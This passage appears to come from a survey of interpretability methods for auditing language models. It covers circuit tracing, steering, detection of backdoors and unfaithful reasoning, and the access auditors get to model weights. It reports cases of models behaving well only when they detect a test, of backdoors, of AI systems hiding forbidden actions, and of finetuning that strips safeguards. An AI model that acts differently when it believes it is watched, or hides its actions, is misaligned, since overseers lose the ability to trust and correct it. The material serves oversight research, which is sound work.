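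A feature can also matter to the model without being useful for steering. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual features of Gemma 2 2B, each in many contexts, and compared how the logits changed. Few features changed the logits in the same direction every time. The direction varied especially widely for features involved in operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, which makes sense because a copying feature should raise the score of a different word in each prompt. Features related to facts, such as which country a city is in, had more consistent effects, but these usually spanned several directions.

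A feature's connections help predict whether it will steer a model. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic described two cross-layer transcoder (CLT) features that both seemed to represent green. They were active on similar texts and promoted similar tokens. When the model had to name the colour of grass, suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

The researchers looked at each feature's strongest connections to later features, weighted by how often the two are active together. The feature that changed the answer connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The second feature connected to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes in software. The researchers therefore asked the model for the hexadecimal code of green, and suppressing the second feature now changed the answer from green's code to blue's.

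They repeated the comparison with ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to have this effect. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing would give about 0.5. With only the texts that activate each feature, the score was 0.457. Adding the tokens that each feature promotes improved the score slightly, to 0.446, while adding the downstream connections instead of those tokens improved it to 0.381. With all three kinds of information, it was 0.355. Connections are therefore informative, but far from enough to identify the right feature reliably, and ten groups is a small sample.

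### Combining a circuit with a steering test

A circuit and a steering test have different weaknesses. The circuit comes from a replacement model, which becomes less accurate over several layers when researchers perturb it. A steering test uses the original model but often measures only the final output, which many mechanisms could produce.

Together they allow more specific predictions. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, the circuit for the Dallas question correctly predicted that swapping "Texas" features for "California" ones would make the model answer "Sacramento". A general disturbance would be very unlikely to produce that answer. The connections of the second green feature led to a similarly specific prediction about a new prompt. Such results are good evidence that the model uses the features roughly as the circuit describes. But the circuit and the test often rely on the same transcoder,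 so a check with neurons or a CAA vector strengthens the evidence.

A failed test is harder to interpret. Suppose "Rome" is 5 logits ahead of the second most likely token, with 3 coming from a circuit through landmark features and 2 from a memorised association. Suppressing the landmark features reduces the lead to 2, so the model still answers "Rome". The circuit is real, but the test fails if the researcher checks only whether the answer changes. Haiku uses both a two-step circuit and a shortcut of this kind to answer the Dallas question. Later components, such as backup attention heads, can also compensate for the change.

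Parallel paths may not explain every failed test, however. If they explain a failure, suppressing both paths together should change the answer. Suppressing a feature on only one path should weaken the features directly after it and, unless something compensates, reduce the answer's lead over the alternatives. If none of this happens, the proposed circuit is probably wrong.

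## Using circuits and steering to audit models

An auditor looks for faults in a model, often without knowing what they are or which prompts will reveal them. The model may have a backdoor, which makes it misbehave only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. It may write out reasoning that has little to do with how it reached its answer, or behave better when it notices a test. Circuits and steering can help find such faults, but they are worth the effort only if simpler methods, such as reading the outputs or training a small classifier, don't do as well.

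### Steering against test awareness and backdoors

One of the clearest successes of steering in an audit involved a closed model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's alignment tests unexpectedly found no misaligned behaviour. The model had become much better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action in them. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the model misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases.

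An alternative to steering is to write more realistic tests, but it is hard to write ones that fool a capable model. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than the steering vector, which came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. However, the vector could have caused some of the misbehaviour directly. Nanda and colleagues consider ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. Comparing the vector with others that disturb the model equally would help.

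Steering has been less successful against backdoors. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning someone has removed their refusal direction so that they comply with almost any request. Individuals upload most of these models, and a user would struggle to tell whether an uploader had also added a backdoor.

Harabor, Ye and colleagues (*Ghost Hunt*, November 2026) tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They reused questions that Anthropic had used to build linear probes for its own backdoored models. Those probes compared activations for answers such as "yes" and "no" to "Are you doing something dangerous?" Without any information about the trigger, the probes predicted almost perfectly when a model would misbehave (above 0.99 out of 1).

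Steering along a direction built from the same questions worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but an auditor would not normally know the trigger. No single intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's written answers.

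The two studies used different models, so they do not directly compare detection with steering. But the linear probes in *AxBench* also detected concepts well and steered poorly. An auditor who suspects a backdoor should probably try a probe before a steering vector.

### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

Probes and most steering vectors require examples of the behaviour, which an auditor may not have for a rare or unexpected fault. Shone and Dunlap tested whether a model's own MLP neurons could do the same jobs without labelled examples or extra training. They used open-weight models and chose neurons by three kinds of evidence:

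- the passages that activate the neuron most strongly
- an automatic description of the neuron
- a reading of its output with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates a model's internal activations into words.

The J-lens is a linear map for each layer, which researchers build by averaging the gradients at many token positions. Some positions have very noisy gradients, so in October 2026 Anthropic described an improved version that groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings.

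A Claude agent or a simple similarity search used this evidence to select neurons for a given concept. The results depended on the alternative:

| Task | Alternative | How neurons compared |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | Keyword or similarity search | Generally better |
| Detecting harmful text | Classifiers trained on labelled examples | Usually worse |
| Steering behaviour | Trained methods | About as good |

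An auditor with good labelled examples should therefore still train a classifier to detect harmful text. Neurons are more useful when such examples don't exist. Neurons did better at steering, where they matched methods that had the advantage of training.

### Hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models

If the original model is available, an auditor can look for what fine-tuning changed instead of searching the whole model. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron before and after fine-tuning in models that researchers had deliberately made faulty. Some had backdoors. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs.

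The researchers used the comparison to identify neurons behind the trained behaviours and to build auditing methods that find such behaviours from the weights. Fine-tuning tended to reuse functions the neurons already had. If this is common, descriptions of neurons in the original model could also help audit its fine-tuned versions.

An even simpler comparison, which needs neither a trained dictionary nor descriptions of neurons, can work well on this kind of model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of the original and fine-tuned models on the first few tokens of random text. They analysed the difference and added it to the model's activations as a steering vector. This revealed what the fine-tuning had been about, even though the text was unrelated.

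Minder and colleagues suspect these traces come from overfitting to a narrow set of examples. The traces largely disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. Models with deliberately added faults may therefore be unrealistically easy to audit, so success on them is weaker evidence that a method would find a fault in a normal chat model. This concern could apply to the neuron results too.

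Shone and Dunlap also studied unlearning, which trains a model to forget hazardous knowledge. They used public models trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge covered by the WMDP benchmark. An auditor cannot tell from a low benchmark score whether the knowledge is gone or hidden. For most of the unlearning methods they tested, it appeared to be hidden. Where unlearning generalised, it seemed to work through a mechanism similar to a backdoor. Internal methods have a clearer advantage here, because the benchmark alone would have suggested that unlearning had worked.

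### What reasoning training changed

Training a model to reason at length changes much more than a narrow fine-tune does. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, studied these changes with small transcoders that imitate only the difference between two models' MLPs. At each layer, they replaced the reasoning model's MLP with the original model's MLP and an adapter:

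$$\hat h_\ell = \hat h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(\hat h'_\ell) + T_\ell(\hat h'_\ell)$$

Here $\hat h'_\ell$ is the residual stream after the reasoning model's attention block, and $T_\ell$ is the adapter. If training had not changed the MLP, the adapter could output zero. Each adapter feature therefore represents part of the change, whereas an ordinary transcoder's features mix old and new computation.

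The adapters learn to match the reasoning model's predictions and activations while keeping few features active. Training also passes each model's activations through the other's remaining layers and penalises differences in the final predictions. This should make it harder for later layers to mask errors from earlier ones.

Hu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model built from it. The table shows how often different substitutes disagreed with the reasoning model about the most likely next token:

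| Substitute for the reasoning model | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Original model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the original MLPs | 28.5% |
| The same with adapters, 0.1 features active per token | 13.6% |
| The same with adapters, 10 features active per token | 9.2% |
| The same with the MLPs fully fine-tuned instead | 8.5% |

The densest adapters came close to full fine-tuning, which suggests that sparsity reduced their accuracy only slightly. Models using the adapters could also write coherent answers thousands of tokens long. In a second comparison, between Qwen2.5-32B and the reasoning model QwQ-32B, adapters nearly matched QwQ-32B's benchmark accuracy. With Qwen2.5-32B's MLPs and no adapters, QwQ-32B showed little sign of reasoning, so the MLP changes were essential.

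A language model sorted the features of one 7B adapter into groups. Only about 9 per cent were directly related to reasoning, such as features that promote the word "Wait". Another 37 per cent responded to mathematics, science or code, and 48 per cent looked like features of any ordinary language model. With all its features, the adapted model scored 55.2 per cent on average across four benchmarks and used 7,216 tokens per answer. Removing each group had these effects:

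| Features removed | Accuracy (points) | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −2.9 | −4,422 |
| Technical subjects | −1.7 | −1,186 |
| General language | −2.7 | −2,240 |

The reasoning features accounted for much of the answers' length, but removing the general language features reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the reasoning features did. An auditor who looked only for typical reasoning phrases would miss much of what the training had changed.

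Hu and colleagues then built attribution graphs to find out why the model so often writes words like "wait". They traced this behaviour to about 5,600 features, or 2.5 per cent of the total, and found that it depended largely on computation already present in the original model. Removing these features from the adapter shortened answers by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of the four benchmarks. Suppressing them in the real reasoning model also shortened its answers, with a slight loss of accuracy.

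The circuit explains where the model's habit of writing "wait" comes from. Auditors could notice the habit without a circuit, and blocking the word might also shorten the model's answers. The adapters do not explain changes to attention, and a feature shows only that an MLP's output changed on certain inputs. Training may have taught the model something new on those inputs, or only slightly rescaled an existing output.

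### Detecting errors from the shape of a graph

A person can take hours to interpret one attribution graph, which is too slow for checking thousands of answers. Some researchers instead calculate statistics about each graph's shape, without labelling any features, and test whether these statistics differ between good and bad answers.

In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) used this approach to study models that answer from retrieved documents. Such models can be wrong even when the documents contain the answer. The researchers collected 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct on each of three sets of questions that require combining several passages. They built attribution graphs with transcoders and merged all the features at each token position into one node.

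Compared with the graphs of incorrect answers, those of correct answers had:

- longer paths from the evidence to the answer
- more connections between tokens
- influence spread over more tokens instead of concentrated on one.

Correct answers also relied more on roughly layers 8 to 18, and incorrect ones more on early layers. Qwen 3 8B showed similar patterns. When some of the retrieved passages were distracting, incorrect answers depended less on the question and more on text that only superficially matched it. Guo and colleagues used the graph statistics to build an error detector, and corrected some of the errors by strengthening the question's influence inside the model.

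These differences may not cause the errors, since hard questions could lead to both more errors and differently shaped graphs. Path length also depends on the kind of transcoder, since cross-layer transcoders give shorter paths than per-layer ones. Some of the statistics are also hard to interpret. One counts groups of three nodes in which two point to the third, and the paper interprets a high count first as information merging and later as information spreading out.

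An auditor can also look for these errors in ways that take less work, such as checking the model's confidence or how much an answer overlaps with the documents. Circuit tracing is worth the extra work only if it catches errors that these methods miss.

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, the Meta study, used the shape of graphs to classify reasoning steps as correct or incorrect, but only in short pieces of reasoning. Correct reasoning can still be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, developed a method called CIE-Scorer to detect this in longer reasoning:

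1. In each sentence, discard the tokens that the model was most certain about.
2. Replace each remaining token with an alternative, let the model finish the sentence, and measure how much its meaning and the model's later predictions change.
3. Select a few tokens with large effects, giving extra weight to uncertain ones, and trace a small circuit around them.
4. Turn each sentence's circuit into a vector with a neural network. These vectors form an "internal" graph of the whole reasoning.
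5. Build an "external" graph from the model's average activations on each sentence, and calculate how far apart the two graphs are. A large distance suggests unfaithful reasoning.

Selecting tokens greatly reduces the compute needed for circuit tracing. CIE-Scorer beat the other detectors on all four datasets in the FaithCoT-Bench benchmark. Many existing detectors evaluate only the written reasoning, for example by prompting another language model to rate whether it is plausible.

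But CIE-Scorer's external graph also comes from the model's activations, not from the text alone. The method therefore compares two descriptions of the model's internal state, and a difference between them may not mean that the text is misleading. The benchmark's labels are based on observable signs of unfaithfulness, because nobody can directly check the model's real reasoning. A detector could score well by learning those signs. Even if the detector is right, an auditor can't learn from a single score what the model was actually doing.

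### The dispute over full reverse engineering

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely and had turned to "pragmatic" interpretability. The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then chooses a task on current models to measure progress on it, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. It tries the simplest methods first, including prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probes and steering.

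The team's experience with SAEs was an important reason. Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately a given number of features could reconstruct activations. The scores improved, but it was unclear what a smaller error meant in practice. They learned more from specific tasks. For example, they expected classifiers built from a few SAE features to work better than ordinary ones on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. SAEs were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

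Nanda and colleagues also see several obstacles to a full account of a model. Reconstruction errors show no sign of disappearing, and models often compensate for ablations, which makes the results hard to interpret. Current models also produce long chains of reasoning and use tools over many steps, so a circuit for one token explains little of what they do. Nanda and colleagues want some ambitious work to continue, but they argue that researchers should also have to show its value on practical tasks, and that an additional researcher is likely to achieve more with the pragmatic approach. They particularly value work that could become useful within two to five years, in case very capable AI arrives that soon.

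*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal essay by an OpenAI researcher, defends the original goal of fully explaining how models work. It compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values, which gives only scattered clues, and a full explanation to using a proper debugger. A full explanation matters most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, for example that a model is honest or that it is only pretending to be. Knowing why a safety method works should also make it easier to predict whether it will work on future models.

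The essay argues that ambitious research does have clear measures of progress. Researchers can ablate everything outside a proposed circuit, or replace activations with values predicted from a written explanation, and see whether the model still works. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, which leaves plenty of room to measure improvement.

The essay's evidence of progress is a comparison with a 2022 circuit in GPT-2, which has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. OpenAI's weight-sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is uneven because, as the essay acknowledges, OpenAI trained these models to be simple. Drori's results also cast doubt on some of the circuits. OpenAI's paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, calls the approach "a very ambitious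 bet". The essay also describes Anthropic's circuit tracing as ambitious, though it gives up some rigour to work on larger models.

One commenter on the essay replied that no person could hold all the details of a large model in mind, and that answering even one narrow question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. Another commenter thought that pragmatic methods can ultimately achieve less, because using them to correct a model makes it more likely to hide what the methods detect. A full explanation might let developers fix the cause.

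Commenters on the DeepMind announcement objected more broadly that planning around practical benefits may discourage the most important discoveries, because scientists such as Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements.

Audits of current models mostly support the pragmatic side, since a single pair of prompts or a simple difference in activations was often enough. The dispute remains open because the ambitious side expects simple methods to fail later, on more capable models that are better at hiding what they are doing.

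### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, has also moved towards practical work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had mainly tried to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

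One reason to audit models with circuits and steering is that reading a model's written reasoning may no longer be enough to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" when they did so.

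The team now focuses on detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also does basic research on how models think and generalise. Anthropic describes its recent techniques as ways to understand a model's inner workings in plain language.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced one such technique, the natural language autoencoder. It consists of two copies of the language model. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from that description. The better the reconstruction, the more information about the activation the description must contain.

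In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. AI agents with access to the descriptions also did better than baseline agents at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, sometimes without seeing its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released versions for popular open-weight models.

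The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods. A description also covers what an activation contains, not how the model computed it. Circuits can still help explain the computation, which matters when investigators want the cause of a behaviour.

Anthropic researchers have continued to study circuits in 2026 as part of their basic research, with work on feature connections in May and on interference weights in August. But a complete map of the model is no longer the team's main priority.

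Goodfire is more optimistic about full explanations. Cammarata argues that if neurons are already readable, researchers can study the network directly and use AI agents to run large numbers of experiments, which could make full explanations much cheaper. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and its chief executive Sam Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

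## What researchers can and cannot do without the weights

Whether an outside researcher can trace or steer a model depends on how much of it the developer makes available. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, which only lets a researcher send inputs and read outputs, from white-box access, which adds the weights, activations and gradients. Several arrangements lie in between, and some let a researcher steer a model but not train a transcoder.

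### Six degrees of access

| Access | Train a transcoder | Compute a graph | Steer | Check another group's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | No | No | No | Only the reported answers |
| Token probabilities | No | No | No | Answers and their probabilities |
| Fine-tuning through a service | No | No | No | How training affects behaviour |
| Remote experiments on activations | If the service can run the training | If the service allows gradients | Yes | Yes, if the service hosts the same model |
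| Full weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights, training data and checkpoints | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, including claims about training |

Most users of a closed model get only text. They can compare its answers to different prompts, and can often use a prompt to produce the same behaviour as a steering vector, but they cannot see its activations. The service may also filter prompts and responses. Casper and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot study these filters separately from the model, so they may not know whether the model or a filter refused a request.

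Token probabilities show how close the model came to a different answer. If a service returned the logits of every token in the vocabulary, a researcher could also work out the width of the residual stream, $d$, but not what the model represents in it. Each list of logits is the product $W_U h$, where $W_U$ is the model's final matrix and $h$ is the final residual stream vector, with $d$ entries. The lists therefore span at most $d$ dimensions, however many prompts the researcher tries, and slightly more than $d$ varied prompts are enough to find $d$. Services usually return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, which makes even this measurement harder.

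Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5. The customer supplies examples and the company updates the weights. Casper and colleagues see this as a way to look for harmful abilities that a developer has tried to remove, because training on a few examples can bring them back. But the customer cannot see what the training changed. In Syed's experiments on Qwen, part of the change from training was a constant steering vector, which nobody could have discovered through a fine-tuning service.

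Steering requires at least remote access to activations. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service built by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, provides this access for open-weight models. Researchers send it the code for an experiment, and its servers run the code on the model and return the requested values. Steering needs little data, but training a transcoder can take terabytes of activations even for a small model, so a remote service would in practice have to train the transcoder on its own machines.

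Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets auditors run any computation on a model but not copy its weights. In their classification, mechanistic interpretability requires at least this level of access.

Researchers with a model's full weights are limited mainly by hardware. Their ability to check a result also depends on what the original researchers published. Two transcoders for the same model can learn different features, so without the original transcoder they may not find the same nodes in a graph.

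White-box access typically does not include the training data, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. Researchers need that data to test claims about where a circuit came from, so they can test them with Pythia or OLMo, whose training data is public, but not with Gemma, Llama or Qwen. Checkpoints saved during training also let them see when the circuit appeared.

### Do closed weights hold back understanding?

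The argument that researchers need the weights of closed models has three premises: a model's outputs are not enough to determine which mechanism produced them, outsiders get only outputs, and open-weight models are imperfect substitutes for closed ones.

There is good evidence that outputs alone don't show how a model reached an answer. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can recall "Austin" directly or identify Texas first, and the output is the same. Asking the model to explain its method is also unreliable. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one, but its circuit had used two parallel paths. Casper and colleagues cite similar evidence that the reasons language models give for their decisions tend not to match how they made them.

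Casper and colleagues also argue that internals can provide evidence that a fault is absent. An auditor might want to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Testing its answers can reveal pandering, but no finite number of tests can rule it out. The auditor would have stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander if no classifier could predict from its activations whether a user had said they were conservative or liberal. However, a classifier can fail because it is designed to detect the wrong kind of pattern, and even a successful one does not show that the model uses the information.

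*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more favourable to testing outputs. It argues that black-box access should be the minimum for an audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system and works regardless of the system's internals. The results also match how the system would behave in practice. This is an advantage over an attribution graph, which describes a replacement model that may work differently from the original. Outputs may be enough for an auditor who wants to know whether a hiring tool treats two groups differently. They are much less useful for finding out why it does so, or whether it would behave the same way in untested situations.

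Outsiders usually get only a closed model's outputs. Casper and colleagues found that, as far as the public knew in early 2024, voluntary outside audits of leading closed models had involved black-box access and limited documentation. Some groups now get access before a model's release. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* reports that METR, a non-profit research organisation, has such access at OpenAI and Anthropic and receives computing credits from the companies it works with. But early access does not necessarily include a model's activations.

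Groups like METR also depend on the companies' consent. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, describes METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as surviving on whatever access they can negotiate. Researchers without such agreements can do less. According to the Federation of American Scientists, companies prohibit outsiders from testing whether someone could jailbreak their models in ways that threaten national security, and do not release reproducible evaluations.

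Even if all three premises hold, closed weights may not be the main obstacle to understanding models. Most of the recent interpretability papers that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues sampled studied weak models, although much stronger open-weight models were available. Many researchers therefore lacked the hardware or tools to use the available weights. Research on closed models has also contributed to understanding. Anthropic developed attribution graphs partly on Haiku and then published the method. Closed weights are a greater obstacle to outsiders who want to check results or study behaviour that only the strongest models show.

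### Open-weight models as stand-ins

How much outsiders lose depends on how similar open-weight and closed models are. They share some mechanisms. For example, researchers have found the circuit that goes from Dallas through Texas to Austin in both Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B. Casper and colleagues also note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients to find harmful prompts for an open-weight model, then trying those prompts on the closed models. This shows that the models respond similarly to some inputs, but they may still compute their answers differently.

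These similarities may overstate how alike open and closed models are. Researchers usually found a circuit in a closed model first and then looked for it in an open-weight one. That approach can confirm shared circuits, but it cannot reveal circuits unique to a closed model that the company has not reported. Most of the shared circuits also involve simple tasks, such as recalling a capital or adding two numbers. The models differed more in planning, where Haiku seemed to plan further ahead than the Qwen 3 models.

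In late 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. The gap matters little for studying two-step recall, which much older and smaller models can already do. It matters more for new behaviours, such as solving hard problems without written reasoning, because outside researchers cannot trace a behaviour until an open-weight model has it.

The open-weight models used for circuit tracing are further behind the best closed models than the best open-weight models are. Public transcoders exist only for models with up to 27 billion parameters, and many studies use models with 8 billion or fewer. Using neurons instead of transcoders may avoid this limit. Cammarata reports that neurons are about as easy to interpret in open-weight models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, as in the much smaller Qwen3-32B. If that holds up, researchers could use much larger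 models as stand-ins for closed ones. But they would still have to trace the circuits those neurons form, and nobody has yet shown that circuits in such large models resemble those in small ones.

Open-weight models are good stand-ins for closed ones when researchers are developing methods or studying mechanisms that many models share. They are weak evidence about a specific closed model, especially for claims that it lacks a certain mechanism. For example, Claude could have a hidden goal even if researchers find none in Gemma.

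### Checking a company's study of its own model

In May 2025, Anthropic released the circuit-tracer library with examples from small Gemma and Llama models. It also provided graphs it had not yet analysed and invited others to study them. Outsiders can test Anthropic's method on these open-weight models, but they cannot repeat its experiments on Claude Haiku because Anthropic did not release Claude's weights.

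Some parts of such a study are easier to check than others:

- **The model's answers.** Anyone can send the same prompts to the service for as long as the company offers that version of the model.
- **The method.** Other groups can apply it to open-weight models, and many of the original findings have counterparts there.
- **The interpretation.** Readers can judge whether the labels fit the published examples, and whether a different explanation would fit equally well.
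- **The interventions.** Outsiders cannot confirm that swapping "Texas" for "California" features made Haiku answer "Sacramento".
- **The selection of examples.** Outsiders have to take the researchers' word for how often their graphs were informative, because they cannot trace a random sample of prompts.

Researchers without the weights also cannot run a control experiment that a study left out. For example, only Anthropic, or someone it gives access to, can compare the steering vector for test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with other vectors that disturb the model equally.

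Open weights make it much easier for outside researchers to check an interpretation. Other researchers soon showed that GPT-6 Astra's edit to Qwen was a form of activation steering, and inneratom-ai tested Goodfire's conclusions about neurons on other models. Both challenged the original interpretations without having to ask the original researchers for access.

In the Astra experiment, outsiders could use Qwen's public weights to find out what the edit did. They could not trace how Astra generated the idea, because its weights are not public.

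A company could make its own studies easier to check without releasing the model, for instance by publishing graphs for a random sample of prompts or running interventions that outside researchers have specified in advance. Readers would still have to trust the company to report the results correctly, but it could no longer choose the examples.

### Why developers keep weights private

Developers have three main reasons for keeping weights private: misuse, theft and competition. Misuse is a serious concern because safety training is easy to undo. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely removed a model's safeguards, and Hugging Face hosts thousands of "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models that people have modified to remove refusal. A developer that detects misuse can suspend a user's account, but it cannot take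 back downloaded weights.

Interpretability adds to this risk because a researcher who finds the refusal direction also learns how to remove it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* warns more generally that overly broad access could help bad actors exploit a system's weaknesses or undermine a company's competitive advantage.

The risk of theft is a reason to limit how many people and machines hold a copy of the weights. Someone who stole them could run the model without paying to train it and without its owner's safeguards. Competitors could also learn how a developer built its model by studying the model's internals.

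These are good reasons not to publish the weights of the most capable models, but weaker reasons to refuse all access to their internals, because a developer can let others experiment on a model without giving them a copy. Casper and colleagues argue that technical, physical and legal safeguards can reduce the risk of leaks to about that of common existing practices. They add that employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly recruit a company's researchers.

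### Experiments without a copy of the model

A developer could offer remote experiments on a closed model in much the same way as NDIF does for open-weight ones. The difficulty is that activations can give the weights away. Leaving out biases, the first step of an MLP layer computes $z = W_1 h$, where $h$ is the layer's input. If a service returned both $h$ and $z$ for $d$ tokens, a researcher could put the inputs side by side in a matrix $H$ and the results in a matrix $Z$. As long as the inputs are linearly independent,

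$$W_1 = Z H^{-1}$$

In Llama 3.1 8B, $d$ is 4,096, so a text of about 3,000 words could be enough to recover one layer's $W_1$, apart from rounding errors. Casper and colleagues warn that products of weights and activations may allow this kind of reconstruction, but say that sharing a small subset of the weights themselves probably poses little risk.

A service that runs experiments for researchers without giving them the weights would have to limit what it returns as well as what it runs. A steering experiment needs to return only text, and a pruned attribution graph is fairly small. Transcoders are riskier to release, because a good one is an approximate copy of the model's MLPs. The developer could train the transcoders and let researchers use them only on the server, but the researchers would then depend on the developer for the quality of the features.

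Casper and colleagues also discuss giving auditors complete access to a mock version of the model and its data. The auditors write and test their code on the mock version, and the developer then runs it on the real model. For circuit tracing, a small model with the same architecture could serve as the mock version. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes when a developer considers a request too risky. They say that designing a service that is comprehensive, flexible and secure is an open research problem.

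Alternatively, auditors can work at the developer's offices, with unrestricted access to the model in a secure room. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. On-site auditors could train transcoders and try unplanned experiments without a remote service's restrictions. But only a few people can work this way, and confidentiality rules may stop them from publishing enough detail for others to check. Financial auditing is a partial precedent, with common standards, confidentiality clauses and legal rules against conflicts of interest.

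### Audits required by law

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers. From 2028, large developers of frontier models must hire an independent auditor every year. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the auditor must report whether the developer complies with the law's rules on safety frameworks and assess its internal controls, including the role of senior staff. The audit therefore mainly covers the company's procedures rather than how its models work.

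The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the clause does not explicitly include weights, activations or gradients. An auditor might be able to argue for them if the developer's safety framework relied on interpretability, such as searching a model's activations for signs of deception before release. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict notes and copies, so the law at least allows for the kind of on-site access that circuit tracing would require.

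The public may learn little from these audits about a model's internals. Developers must publish the audit report but can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive information. DLA Piper notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the full version. A detailed circuit in a closed model could easily count as a trade secret. An earlier version of the bill required the report to describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed. If developers leave that description in, readers could at least learn whether the auditor looked inside the model.

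The proposed federal SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The Act's three sponsors in the House of Representatives released an outline on 19 November 2026, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the discussion draft that followed.

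Neither Hashim and colleagues' article nor the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentions access to activations or weights. Testing a model could mean only sending it prompts at the company's offices. But evaluators who already work at the company could run interpretability experiments without the weights leaving its servers. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

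Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent organisations to do the testing. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. How much these auditors can learn about a model's mechanisms will depend on whether their contracts give them access to its internals.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, according to Legisletter's summary, *S. 2938*. The department could then train transcoders, trace circuits and investigate how training produced those circuits. Independent researchers would still need the department's permission to repeat the work.
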